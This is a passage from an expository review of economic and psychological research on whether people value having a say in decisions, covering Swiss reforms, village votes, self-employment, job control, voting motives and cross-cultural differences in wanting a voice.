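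Looking for the reason, she found that people did not become less satisfied with public spending, their health or their finances, though they might have if services had got worse. But people who could vote felt they had less political influence, by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and became less interested in politics. Life satisfaction fell by 0.056 points more among people on the electoral register, who made up 84% of the sample. Together with the average fall of 0.038 points, this implies a fall of about 0.047 points for registered voters and almost no change for everyone else. Like Frey and Stutzer's comparison with foreigners, however, the difference between the two groups is significant only at the 10% level.

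Flèche concludes that people dislike losing influence over decisions, whatever is decided. This is plausible, but people also want influence because it may get them better results later. A mother who is happy with the village school today may worry about what the canton will do with it. The final version reports that the effect was largest among people who expected to benefit most from involvement in political decisions, which could fit either explanation.

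Life satisfaction was lower in the year of the reform and for the next two years, but by the third year the effect was close to zero. People may have got used to the new arrangements.

If so, the 0.038 may be too high. The cantons reformed at different times, so the 2015 analysis partly compares people in a canton that has just reformed with people in cantons that reformed earlier. If satisfaction is recovering in the earlier cantons at that point, the new reform will look more harmful than it is. *The Effects of Jurisdictional Reforms on Political Disaffection* (Hegewald and Strebel, 2023) describes this general problem and uses a newer method that avoids it.

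### Mergers that people voted for, and mergers they didn't

Hegewald and Strebel studied Swiss municipalities that merged between 1999 and 2019. A merger also moves decisions to a larger government, but it usually needs majority approval from voters in every municipality involved. They compared 1,246 members of the Swiss Household Panel whose municipality merged with 20,418 whose municipality never voted on a merger. People in merged municipalities did not lose trust in the government, become less satisfied with democracy or feel they had less influence. Their interest in politics rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

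Hegewald and Strebel think the vote protected people from the bad feelings that mergers cause elsewhere. After Denmark imposed large mergers in 2007, for example, trust in local politicians and satisfaction with democracy fell, though satisfaction with democracy had mostly recovered 14 years later. But people who vote for a merger presumably expect to benefit from it, and they might have been just as content if the canton had imposed the same merger without a vote.

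To deal with this, Hegewald and Strebel also compared the merged municipalities with ones that had voted to merge but couldn't because a neighbour refused, and again found no sign of harm. This comparison is fairer because both groups had wanted to merge. But it included only 357 people whose merger had fallen through, and their disappointment could make the people who got their merger look more content than they were.

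The closest case to a forced merger in the Swiss data is in the canton of Glarus, which turned 25 municipalities into 3 in 2011 without letting any of them refuse. Satisfaction with democracy fell by about 0.4 points compared with places that never considered a merger, and interest in politics fell by 0.3. This fits the idea that people object to having no say in a reform. But the survey had only 79 people from Glarus, and the differences from places that merged by choice in the same year could be due to chance. The people of Glarus had also approved the plan in 2007 at the canton's open-air citizens' assembly, so they lacked a veto for each municipality rather than any say at all. If lost influence were the cause, one would also expect them to feel less influential afterwards, but they didn't.

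None of these results concerns life satisfaction, so they can't confirm or refute Flèche's. Wilner (2020), in *How do citizens perceive centralization reforms?*, compared life satisfaction before and after France merged many of its regions in 2016. He found no fall, and in regions that larger neighbours had absorbed, life satisfaction rose and unemployment fell faster. Perhaps people accept a more distant government if their prospects improve, as the instrumental view predicts. But unlike Swiss voters, French voters couldn't challenge a region's decisions in a binding referendum. They had much less influence to lose, so they may not have minded when their regional government moved to another city.

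### Village votes in Indonesia

In all of this work, governments or voters decided who got which procedure. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken instead assigned the procedure at random to 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing projects, such as a road or a well, for a development programme to pay for. Representatives made the choice at a meeting in some villages, while all adults could vote in the others.

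The villages chose fairly similar projects whether or not villagers could vote, but villagers were much more satisfied where they could. They also knew more about the project, expected to benefit more from it, and were more willing to contribute to it. Because Olken assigned the procedure at random, differences in language or culture are unlikely to explain these results. They are the best evidence that the right to vote on a decision can please people even when it hardly changes what they get.

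It is weaker evidence that villagers valued voting for itself. Those who could vote thought the project would do them more good, and they may have been pleased for that reason. A villager who knows that most of her neighbours voted for a well has reason to think the village needs one. If she hears that a few representatives chose it, she may suspect that they put it next to their own houses. The villagers were also rating a project rather than their lives, and as in Switzerland, people may be pleased with how their community decides things without being happier overall.

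Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov reported a similar experiment in 250 Afghan villages in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (2017). People there were also more satisfied after a secret ballot than after a consultation meeting. But the ballots changed the results too, because local elites had influenced what the meetings chose. The villagers therefore had good reason to prefer a ballot for the results it produced.

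Both experiments held the ballots they offered, so neither can separate the effect of having a right to vote from the effect of using it. A researcher could separate the two by letting representatives choose the project in every village, but giving some villages the right to demand a vote if enough people signed a petition. Most of those villages would probably never hold one. If their residents were more satisfied than residents of villages without the right, and the representatives had chosen the same projects, this would support Frey and Stutzer's claim that people value a right they don't use.

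## Is control over one's work worth lower pay?

Most employees take instructions every working day, so if people value deciding for themselves, it should show at work. The self-employed look like the clearest case. Many of them earn less than they could as employees, yet on average they are more satisfied with their jobs.

In *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, Hamilton (2000) estimated that people who had been in business for ten years had median earnings 35% lower than employees. Most owners started on lower pay than employees and got smaller increases, but stayed in business anyway. Hamilton concluded that self-employment must have substantial benefits besides money.

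### More satisfied without a boss

Frey and Benz (2003), in *Being Independent Is a Great Thing*, argue that the main benefit is independence. They compared job satisfaction in three countries:

| | Self-employed | Employees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1984–2000 (scale 0–10) | 7.45 | 7.24 | 0.21 |
| Britain, 1991–1999 (scale 1–7) | 5.61 | 5.40 | 0.21 |
| Switzerland, 1999 (scale 0–10) | 8.47 | 8.06 | 0.41 |

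These gaps are modest, between about a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation. They remained when Frey and Benz controlled for income, working hours, occupation and industry.

Cheerful people may be more likely to start businesses. To check this, Frey and Benz followed the same people over time in Germany and Britain. Those who became self-employed and remained so gained about 0.4 points in satisfaction in each country. Employees who moved once to a new firm gained only about 0.1, so a fresh start explains little of the increase. However, people who left self-employment for good didn't become less satisfied. This suggests that people move in whichever direction suits them, and that those who stay self-employed are the ones who enjoy it.

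After the Berlin Wall fell, East Germans had a new opportunity to work for themselves. The communist government had severely restricted self-employment, and the share of workers who were self-employed rose from about 2% in 1989 to over 7% in 1993. People who set up on their own just after the Wall fell were about 1.5 points more satisfied in 1990 than employees, even after allowing for how satisfied they remembered being with life in 1985. But the published shares imply that the survey included only about two dozen of these people, and they had still chosen to go into business. In later years the gap was smaller and not always statistically significant.

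Frey and Benz also reasoned that if people dislike hierarchy, employees should be happier in small firms. They were in all three countries, and firm size accounted for about a sixth of the satisfaction gap between employees and the self-employed in Germany and about half in Britain and Switzerland. But satisfaction was lowest in firms of a few hundred people and slightly higher in the largest ones, where one would expect the most hierarchy. Employees may also be happier in small firms because the firms are friendlier or the work is more varied.

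The British survey asked how satisfied people were with particular aspects of their jobs. The advantage of the self-employed in job satisfaction grew when Frey and Benz adjusted for satisfaction with job security and hours, but disappeared when they adjusted instead for satisfaction with "being able to use their own initiative" and with "the actual work itself". They call this strong evidence that people value independence for its own sake. The evidence is weaker than they claim, because a question about the work itself is almost the same as a question about job satisfaction. Adjusting for it would remove nearly any difference in job satisfaction between two groups, including one that came from more interesting tasks.

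Benz and Frey (2004), in *Being independent raises happiness at work*, extended the comparison to 23 countries and found that autonomy fully explained the gap in Western Europe, North America and Eastern Europe. In a published reply, Lindh (2004) accepted most of this but pointed out that people who seek self-employment probably value autonomy more than others do, so the results don't mean that a randomly chosen employee would be happier self-employed. In addition, some people are self-employed only because nobody will hire them.

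### Is the pay really lower?

According to *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice*, self-employed people hide roughly 25% of their income when they answer household surveys. Suppose an employee earns $100 and a self-employed person reports $65. If the $65 is three quarters of what he earns, his true income is about $87, and the gap shrinks from 35% to 13%. Astebro and Chen (2014), in *The entrepreneurial earnings puzzle*, found that a similar correction turned a 4% shortfall into an advantage of more than 42%, though they admit this rests on some unpalatable assumptions.

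Some people may also accept low pay in the hope of a large payoff. In *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2024) used American tax records to study people who were self-employed in at least 12 of the 16 years from 2000 to 2015. About 57% of them earned less than employees with similar education, skills, industry and family circumstances. They averaged $38,000 a year, while the other 43% averaged $262,000. Someone who thought she had a 43% chance of joining the higher-earning group would expect to earn about $134,000 a year on average, more than twice what long-term employees averaged. She could start a business for the money alone, even though she would probably end up in the lower-earning group.

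She can also go back to a job if the business fails. Dillon and Stanton (2017) argue in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* that this option makes self-employment more worth trying than a single year's earnings suggest. But these arguments explain why people start better than why they stay, since after twelve years of earning $38,000, most people presumably know that self-employment isn't making them rich.

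In the journal version, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2026) conclude that non-financial motives play only a limited role in self-employment. This is reasonable as a claim about where most self-employment income goes, because people who earned less than similar employees received only 16% of it. It is less convincing as a claim about motives, because each person should count equally, whatever they earn. After the researchers corrected for the income that sole proprietors typically hide, the share earning less than similar employees fell from 57% to 37%, which is still a large minority who may be giving up income for some other benefit.

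It is hard to tell why people accept lower pay to work for themselves. Suppose Hannah, an electrician, makes $50,000 working for herself and could make $60,000 at a firm. She may dislike having a boss, but she may also want to pick up her children at three, enjoy her regular customers, or plan to sell the business when she retires. She may not even know that the firm would pay more. An economist who calls the $10,000 difference her "taste for autonomy" is labeling a gap he can't explain.

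### Job control and health

Most people work for somebody else, so their control over their work depends on how much their employer allows. In 1979 the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed what became known as the *demand-control model*. He described jobs by their demands, such as workload and time pressure, and by their *decision latitude*, which combines authority over one's own work with the chance to use one's skills. A surgeon and a worker on a fast assembly line both face high demands, but the surgeon can decide how to meet them. Karasek predicted that jobs with high demands and little latitude would cause the most strain.

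The Whitehall II study, which began in 1985 with more than 10,000 British civil servants, tested whether low control also harms health. Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported in 1997 that people with little control over their work in two surveys three years apart had nearly twice the odds of later heart disease as people with a lot of control both times. The result was similar when personnel managers rated the jobs, so it didn't come only from unhappy people describing their jobs too negatively. But job demands made no difference, which doesn't fit Karasek's idea that the combination of high demands and low control harms health.

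Civil servants with little control were mostly in the lower grades, where people tend to have less money and to have had poorer childhoods. The researchers adjusted for grade and for risk factors such as smoking, but two people in the same grade can still have had very different lives. Poor health can also keep someone from getting a job with more control. In 2012 Mika Kivimäki and colleagues combined data on almost 200,000 European workers and found a smaller effect. People with demanding jobs and little control were 23% more likely to develop heart disease. The increase was 43% in published studies and 16% in previously unpublished ones. Leaving out illness in the first few years did not weaken the result, so existing illness is unlikely to explain it.

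The health findings give some support to self-determination theory's claim that autonomy is a need, but they don't show that people value control for its own sake. Even if low control does damage hearts, someone could want more control only to avoid a heart attack.

### A trial of more control

The Work, Family, and Health Network, a group of American researchers, ran a trial in the IT division of a large company. They randomly chose some teams for a programme that let staff decide when and where they worked as long as they got the work done. The programme also trained managers to be more supportive of employees' lives outside work.

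In 2016, Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues reported the programme's effects on 867 employees. It reduced burnout, stress and psychological distress over a year and raised job satisfaction among people who joined the study before the company announced a merger. It did very little for those who joined afterwards, perhaps because choosing one's hours matters less to people who expect to lose their jobs.

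This is good evidence that employers can make people happier by changing how they work, but weaker evidence about control, because the programme also changed how managers behaved. Some of the benefit came from fewer clashes between family and work, which is a reason to want control over one's hours for its results rather than for its own sake. In 2023 Lisa Berkman and colleagues reported that the programme made no significant overall difference to employees' risk of heart disease, in this trial or in a second one in nursing homes, although it seemed to help those who started with a higher risk.

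### What people would pay to set their own hours

Ordinary wage data suggest that jobs with more control pay more, not less. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) found that Americans who could vary when they started or finished work earned about 6% more than similar workers who couldn't. Employers probably give this freedom to people they also pay well, for reasons the data don't record.

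Mas and Pallais therefore ran an experiment while hiring telephone interviewers for a real call centre. About 7,000 applicants chose between two descriptions of the job, usually an ordinary one from nine to five on weekdays and a randomly chosen alternative. The researchers also varied the difference in pay at random, which let them work out how much people would give up to avoid each alternative:

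| Alternative to nine to five on weekdays | Average pay cut people would take to avoid it |
|---|---|
| Employer sets new hours every week, including evenings and weekends | 20% |
| Employer sets the hours once, before the job starts, possibly including evenings and weekends | 20% |
| Noon to eight on weekdays | 14% |
| Nine to five from Thursday to Monday | 19% |

The pay given up in the first row seems to have been mainly for avoiding bad hours rather than for freedom from an employer's decisions, because people disliked a fixed weekend schedule almost as much as the arrangement in that row. This comparison is imprecise. Going by the published margins of error, a difference of up to about 10% of pay could have gone unnoticed.

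In a more precise, direct test, applicants would on average give up only 2.8% of their pay to set their own schedule instead of working nine to five. In a national survey the figure was 2.5%, give or take about 0.8 points. Even these figures include the value of practical benefits, such as being able to see a dentist during working hours, so people seem to give up little pay for the pleasure of deciding. Both figures are smaller, as shares of the money involved, than what people gave up in most laboratory experiments on the control premium.

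People differ widely around this average. A quarter of those who already had flexible schedules would give up at least 16% of their pay to keep them, but some people preferred to have no choice. When Mas and Pallais asked a separate group why they would turn down a job that let them choose how many hours to work, one answered, "I like it when someone tells me how long I should work." Others worried that they wouldn't make themselves work enough. These answers fit the delegation view, though people who worry about working too little are also thinking about results.

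Other surveys suggest that people value schedule control more highly. *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2023) found that setting one's own schedule was worth about as much as a 9% raise. The estimates may differ because people imagine different alternatives. Control is worth more to someone who expects her employer to pick bad hours than to someone who is sure of working nine to five. *Commuting Time, Flexibility, and Job Security* (Van Landeghem, Dohmen and Hole) found that Flemish employees would give up a substantial amount for flexible schedules, and about as much in 2025 as in 2022.

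People will also accept lower pay for a say at work, even without the power to decide. *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work* (Lewis, 2023), a survey experiment, found that American workers would give up an average of 3% of their wages for a union, 4% for a personnel department that asks for their views, and 5% for a group in which staff and managers solve problems together. But they may have expected any of these to improve their working conditions.

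Two recent studies give reasons to doubt estimates of how much pay people would give up for control over their work. *Job Ads as Signals* reports an experiment in which many German workers valued a public transport pass at more than twice its known price. When an employer advertises one benefit, people also change their beliefs about conditions the advertisement doesn't mention. An offer to let staff set their own hours could likewise suggest a relaxed boss. *Pay Beliefs and the Amenity-Pay Tradeoff* (Andresen, Bhuller and Løvgren, 2026) found that people expect jobs with better conditions to pay more. Someone in a pleasant, badly paid job may therefore never have decided that the conditions were worth the lower pay.

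### Hours, methods and orders

The best experiments are on control over hours, but people seem to value that control mostly because it gets them convenient hours. The evidence that people value control apart from pay and results is better for control over how they do the work, although those studies are less rigorous.

Toby Wall and colleagues studied a British confectionery factory in the 1980s where groups of workers shared out tasks and organized production themselves, without a supervisor for each group. They were more satisfied with the work itself than workers under ordinary supervision, and remained so for the study's two and a half years. Their motivation and performance did not clearly improve, so better results probably don't explain their satisfaction. But the researchers couldn't assign workers at random, and running a production line together may be more interesting than taking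 orders on one. The workers' mental health also didn't improve, which counts against the idea that control over methods meets a basic need.

In a randomized study published in 1983, Susan Jackson had some units of a hospital outpatient department hold regular staff meetings about their work. After six months, staff in these units felt they had more influence and fewer conflicting demands than other staff did, and people with fewer conflicting demands reported less strain. The meetings also gave people information, so influence may not have been what helped.

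It is harder to tell whether people mind taking orders as such. In Germany and Britain, self-employed people were more satisfied than employees in equally small firms, which suggests that having no boss adds to satisfaction. But self-employed people usually also choose their own methods, and no study has separated the two by randomly assigning some workers a boss who lets them work as they like.

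Software that assigns tasks and tracks workers could help to separate the effect of losing control over methods from the effect of taking orders from a boss, because it can take away that control without a human giving orders. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 94 samples, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronically monitored workers reported slightly more stress and did not perform better. Workers had more favourable attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less intrusive. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned such software in a real workplace and measured well-being, so it is hard to know whether workers mind losing the choice of how to work or mainly dislike being watched.

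## Why people vote when one vote almost never decides

People who control their working hours get practical benefits, such as time to see a dentist, but a single vote in a national election almost never gets the voter anything, because the same side would have won without it. Yet in most democracies, more than half of citizens vote. Unless they overestimate how much one vote can do, they must vote for some reason other than the effect on their own lives.

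### The calculus of voting

The economist Anthony Downs raised this puzzle in 1957, and the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave it its standard form in 1968:

$$R = pB - C + D.$$

Here $R$ is the overall reward from voting, and a person votes if $R$ is positive. $p$ is the chance that her vote decides the election, and $B$ is how much she would gain if her side won. $C$ is the burden of voting, mostly time and effort. $D$ is the benefit of voting itself, which she gets whoever wins.

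Suppose Irene expects to gain $6,000 if her candidate becomes president, and voting takes half an hour that she values at $10. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 election. At those odds, $pB$ is a hundredth of a cent. Even if she expected to gain $1 million, $pB$ would be less than two cents. So Irene will vote only if $D$ is worth at least about $10 to her.

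Adding $D$ makes the formula fit the fact that people vote, but it could make the formula fit any evidence. If Irene votes, her $D$ must be more than $10, and if her neighbour stays at home, his must be less. Ordeshook (2006), looking back on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, writes that he and Riker mainly wanted to show that people respond to how close an election is. But adding $D$ raised the question of whether they had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. Procedural utility faces the same complaint, and the remedy in both cases is to say beforehand what $D$ consists of and when it should disappear.

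Riker and Ordeshook mainly had civic duty in mind. If Irene votes out of duty, we would expect her to vote even when she dislikes all the candidates and nobody will know whether she voted.

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people vote to express an allegiance, much as fans cheer for a team without expecting the noise to win the match. This theory, called *expressive voting*, predicts that people will stay home if they feel no allegiance to anyone or anything on the ballot. They may also vote for things they would not choose if the decision were theirs alone. For example, someone can vote for a tax that would cost them $1,000 at almost no expected cost, because their vote is so unlikely to decide whether it passes.

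Irene may also vote because other people would think less of her if she didn't. If so, she should lose interest in voting once nobody can find out whether she voted.

### Voting for other people's sake

Defenders of the instrumental view can reply, as Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007, that $B$ should include benefits to other people. Suppose Irene thinks her candidate would make 300 million Americans better off by an average of $100 each. The total is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing it about is worth $500. If she cares about a stranger's dollar a twentieth as much as her own, voting is worth $25 to her, more than the $10 it costs. The argument works in large countries as well as small ones, because a larger electorate lowers the chance of being decisive but raises the number of people who benefit.

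This is a good argument that voting can be sensible, but it works only if Irene is fairly sure she is right about the candidates. If she thinks there is a 55% chance that her candidate would do $100 of good per person and a 45% chance that he would do $100 of harm, the expected benefit falls by nine tenths, and the vote is worth only $2.50 to her. She would have to be at least 70% sure to break even.

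Some evidence also suggests that many voters don't think this way. In *How Much Am I Bid on This Donkey (or Elephant)?*, the journalist Badger describes a survey by the political scientists Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler, who asked 1,000 adults how much they would pay to decide alone which party won their seat in Congress. This sets $p$ to 1, so anyone who cares about the effect on millions of people should offer something. Yet 55% said they would pay nothing. Some may have found the idea of buying an election offensive, so the answers probably understate how much people cared about the result.

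Enos and Fowler also ran an experiment in a Massachusetts district where an election for the state legislature had ended in a tie. Before the rerun, they reminded randomly chosen voters of the tie, which should have made a single vote seem far more valuable. The reminder had little or no effect on most people's turnout.

### Letters about the neighbours

The best-known test of social pressure is Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*. In the United States, how people voted is secret, but whether they voted is a public record. Before a primary election in Michigan in August 2006, the researchers randomly chose 80,000 households to get one of four letters and compared them with about 100,000 households that got none. Every letter urged people to do their civic duty, and three of them added something:

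| Letter | Turnout | Difference from no letter (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% | +1.8 |
| Added that researchers would check whether they voted | 32.2% | +2.5 |
| Added the household's own voting record | 34.5% | +4.8 |
| Added the neighbours' records too, and promised an update after the election | 37.8% | +8.1 |

The appeal to duty raised turnout less than a quarter as much as the threat of exposure to the neighbours did. With so many households, chance can't explain the difference. But a letter can only remind people of a duty they already know about, whereas the threat of exposure was new. The comparison therefore shows that a campaign can raise turnout more by appealing to reputation than to duty, not that reputation is the main reason people vote. Almost 30% voted without getting any letter, and we can't tell from the experiment why they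 did.

People also disliked the pressure. According to the research network J-PAL, many households that got their neighbours' voting records phoned to ask for no more letters.

In *Voting to Tell Others*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2017) tried to measure, in money, how much people value their reputation. They looked up who had voted in the 2010 congressional election, then sent interviewers to 13,197 households near Chicago to ask about it. Some households got a flyer beforehand saying the survey would be about voting. The flyer made non-voters less likely to take part but didn't make voters more likely to, so people seem to be more ashamed of not voting than proud of voting.

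The interviewers then offered some people a shorter survey if they said they hadn't voted. Voters almost never took this offer, although it would have saved them eight minutes. Without such an offer, nearly half of the non-voters falsely said they had voted.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimated from these choices that being able to tell others truthfully that one had voted was worth between $5 and $15. That would cover much or all of Irene's $10. But the estimate depends on how much people dislike lying, because someone who lies easily can have the same reputation without voting. In a separate experiment, they told people before an election that someone would come and ask whether they had voted. They found only suggestive evidence that this raised turnout, which is less than one would expect if the question alone were worth $10 to most people.

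When Swiss cantons introduced postal voting, it became easier to vote but harder for neighbours to see who did. Patricia Funk found that turnout rose little on average, and that it did worst in cantons where many people live in small communities. We would expect this if some people had been voting to be seen at the polling station.

### Backing a candidate who will lose

Reputation can explain why people turn out, but not whom they vote for, since the ballot is secret. In *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, Pons and Tricaud (2018) studied that choice in French elections, where the top two candidates go through to a second round and a third can join them only with the votes of more than 12.5% of registered citizens. They compared districts where the third candidate finished just above this threshold with districts where the third finished just below it, because these districts should otherwise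 be much alike.

When a third candidate could stand, more people voted for somebody, but the top two candidates got fewer votes. The third candidate took votes mostly from whichever of the two was politically closer, and in about a fifth of the races that candidate lost the election as a result. Many voters therefore helped to elect the candidate they liked least, when they could have voted for their second choice to prevent it.

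Pons and Tricaud conclude that these people care more about expressing a preference than about who wins. This fits Brennan and Lomasky's theory well, as does the rise in turnout once people had a candidate they wanted to support. But although expressive voting hurt the third candidate's supporters as a group, each of them gave up very little, because each had a very small chance of changing the result. The election results don't show how many would still have voted this way if they alone had decided the winner.

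### Changing the odds in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the chance that one vote decides the result. David Levine and Thomas Palfrey held elections in groups of 3 to 51 people, with money at stake and a cost for voting. Turnout was lower in larger groups, as the $pB$ term predicts, but in the largest groups more people voted than would have if everyone had calculated correctly.

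The theory of expressive voting makes a different prediction, that people will vote more generously when their vote is less likely to affect the result. The evidence is mixed. Morton and Tyran describe an earlier experiment in which voters chose between an option that paid them more and one that was fairer and better for the majority. Voters chose the two options about equally often, and were more likely to choose the fair one when their vote was less likely to count. In another earlier experiment, Tyran had people vote on whether everyone should give their money to charity. Support did not depend on the chance of being decisive in the way the theory predicts. People tended to vote for the donation when they expected others to do so.

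People may also vote because they overestimate their influence. In *Why votes have value* (Dittmann, Kübler and colleagues, 2014), people bid and paid for a place in a vote, although it was worth nothing in theory because everyone wanted the same result and voting brought no other benefit. In their 2010 version, *Why Votes have a Value*, the more people overestimated their chance of being decisive, the more they bid, and asking them to estimate that chance lowered what they would pay.

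An earlier version, also called *Why Votes Have a Value*, concluded instead that people enjoy being part of a group that exercises power. The later explanation seems better. The bids disappeared when the vote didn't affect anybody's money, which is hard to explain if people simply enjoy taking part. The influence of people's estimates also suggests that they bid because they wrongly expected to affect the result. But people who wanted to share in real power would also lose interest in a vote with no consequences, so enjoyment of that power may account for some of the bids.

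### Selling the right to vote

Frey and Stutzer argue from the Swiss data that people may value the right to vote without caring much about voting. *Do people care about democracy?* (Güth and Weck-Hannemann, 1997) showed how to measure the value of that right in money, by letting people sell their vote in the German parliamentary election of October 1994. Experiments of this kind draw the price at random, as with Petra's lotteries, so people have no reason to name any price other than the lowest they would accept.

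Students rarely vote in elections for their university's parliament. In later experiments, Stephan Tontrup and Rebecca Morton offered students money to give up their right to vote in a real election of this kind. Significantly more students refused to sell the right than later voted (Tontrup and Morton 2015, *The Value of the Right to Vote*). Students were also more willing to take money for not voting than for giving up the right, although they wouldn't vote in either case.

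In a related experiment at the University of Münster, where turnout is normally about 20%, Tontrup and Morton paid people to vote instead. Their 2011 plan, *Exploring the Value of Voting Rights*, had students name a price of up to €10 for taking part. *Abstinence is not Indifference* (Tontrup and Morton, 2017) reports that 95% of the students offered money voted. A surprise quiz afterwards showed that these students, including those who would not have voted without the money, had learned more about the election. Tontrup and Morton conclude that non-voters are not indifferent to democracy.

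The refusals to sell are good evidence that people can value a right they don't use. But some of the students who refused probably meant to vote and then forgot, and the number who refuse must depend on the price. A student who takes money for not voting can also still change her mind and give up the payment, while one who has sold the right cannot. That option is worth something even on the instrumental view, though probably not much in a student election. The quiz results are weaker evidence, because a student who has accepted money to vote may feel she owes it to the researchers to do it properly.

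### Prices from surveys

Surveys can ask about larger sums, but the answers are hypothetical. Bahamonde (2022), *Still for Sale*, used a *list experiment*, in which people say how many things on a list they would do but not which ones. Some people's lists include selling their vote and others' don't, and comparing the two groups' counts shows roughly how many would sell without anyone having to admit to it. Of 1,479 American voters, about 25% would sell, for at least $418. That is millions of times $pB$ for Irene's vote. But a seller usually has to vote for the buyer's candidate, so a high price may reflect a dislike of corruption as well as the value of the vote.

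People seem willing to pay much less for a vote than they would demand to give one up. An essay called *How Much Revenue Could You Raise With a Poll Tax?* argues that a charge of even $100 would make turnout crash, and that everybody knows this. If so, few people value casting their own vote at $100 or more. The prediction is plausible, but it concerns only using the right to vote. Someone who wouldn't pay $100 to vote this year might still refuse $100 to give up the right.

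Much larger figures come from surveys about whether a country should have elections at all. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) asked 2,000 people in each of three countries to compare imaginary societies that differed in several ways, including the respondent's own income and whether there were free elections. On average, people would have needed extra income of 1.7 times the national average in Brazil, 2.2 times in the United States and 2.4 times in France to accept a society without elections.

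These figures are rough because the incomes on offer ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average. Nobody chose between elections and a tripled income, and the researchers got the larger sums by extrapolating in a straight line from the smaller ones. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026), which uses a newer survey of eight countries, estimates the value of having elections at two to three times average income in the United States but only a quarter to a third of average income in urban China.

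Even if the figures were exact, they would be weak evidence on whether people value having a say for its own sake. A country without elections may also have corrupt officials and no way to remove them, so someone who cared only about results could still strongly want elections. She could also want everyone else to vote and not mind losing her own vote.

### Duty, reputation or control

Turnout is poor evidence for the autonomy view. A single vote in a national election almost never decides the result, and in the best experiments people respond to what others will think of them. Voting to keep the neighbours' good opinion is closer to the relational view, although these voters have to earn their standing by taking part, while the relational view says people learn their standing from how an authority treats them.

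The refusals to sell are more promising evidence. Reputation is less likely to explain them if the researchers kept the students' names secret, as they planned in the experiment that paid people to vote. But duty could explain them. A student who doesn't bother to vote may still think it shameful to sell her vote, just as Norma refuses to hand over a decision she would rather not have. In that case, her price measures how she feels about selling, and she might hardly notice if the university quietly dropped her from the electoral roll. Tontrup and Morton say that people value their "status as a voter", which fits the relational view at least as well as the autonomy view.

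*Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice* (Mechtenberg and Tyran 2018) comes closer to testing whether people want to decide. Groups in the experiment could settle a question by voting or leave it to an expert, and everyone wanted the right answer. Voters gathered more information than standard theory predicts, and they made more effort when they had asked for a vote than when the experimenters imposed one. This suggests that people take a decision more seriously when they have chosen to make it themselves. However, the people who ask for a vote may also be the ones who enjoy working on the problem, whoever decides.

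## How the wish for a say differs between cultures and people

Most of the experiments on voice and control took place in the United States and Western Europe, often with students. Some findings suggest that the preference is more general. People in France and Japan put a similar value on keeping a decision for themselves when the alternative was a computer program, with nobody else involved. In the 30-country survey, fairness was consistently the best predictor of whether people saw the police as legitimate. But people in different cultures could all want a say and still differ in how much they mind not having one.

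### Accepting unequal power

The psychologist Geert Hofstede used the term *power distance* for how far people regard differences in power as natural or even desirable. Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001) argued in *Culture and Procedural Justice* that people object to having no voice mainly when this breaks the norms of their culture. A boss who decides alone should therefore cause less resentment where people accept unequal power.

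In one experiment, 136 American and 118 Chinese students imagined working for a company that had just reorganized. Some read that their new manager repeatedly consulted the staff before deciding. Others read that the manager decided alone and announced the decision, and a third group read nothing about the manager's style. Everyone then rated how committed they would feel to the company. A similar experiment with 183 American and 114 Mexican business students left out the third group.

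| Average commitment | No voice | No information | Voice | Gap between voice and no voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (scale 1–5) | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| China (scale 1–5) | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| United States (scale 1–7) | 3.1 | – | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Mexico (scale 1–7) | 3.8 | – | 4.8 | 1.0 |

Having no voice lowered students' commitment most in the United States. The drop was about two thirds as large in Mexico and about a third as large in China. Students who had a voice were about equally committed in all three countries.

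Most cross-cultural studies of justice compare two countries, usually China and the United States, and attribute any difference to culture without measuring culture itself. Brockner and colleagues measured it by asking people how much they agreed with statements, for example that it is better not to question those in authority. Agreement averaged 2.7 out of 5 among the Chinese students and 1.8 among the Americans. In a comparison that used a 7-point scale, Mexicans averaged 3.9 and Americans 3.2.

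In both experiments, people who accepted unequal power reacted less to having no voice. Once the researchers allowed for this, nationality no longer made a significant difference. In the Chinese experiment, however, power distance didn't make a significant difference either when the analysis included both it and nationality, so the evidence that power distance is the cause comes mainly from the Mexican experiment. The researchers also couldn't assign power distance at random, so people who accept unequal power may differ in other ways, such as having had bosses who punished staff for speaking up.

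The same pattern appeared in real situations. When students recalled a recent dispute, having had a voice correlated with satisfaction with the outcome at 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong, where power distance was higher. Among employees of a pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou, China, feeling influential at work correlated with commitment to the company at 0.38 for those less accepting of unequal power, and at close to zero for those more accepting of it. This difference arose within a single company, so the Chinese shouldn't be treated as having one attitude to voice. But contented employees may overestimate their influence, so the correlations don't show that influence made them more committed.

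Earlier research gave mixed results. In 1997, Allan Lind, Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo found that people who had a voice in a dispute thought the process fairer, and that this link was equally strong in cultures with high and low power distance (acceptance of unequal power). Perhaps people in most cultures think it is fairer to be heard, but differ in how much they blame an authority for not listening.

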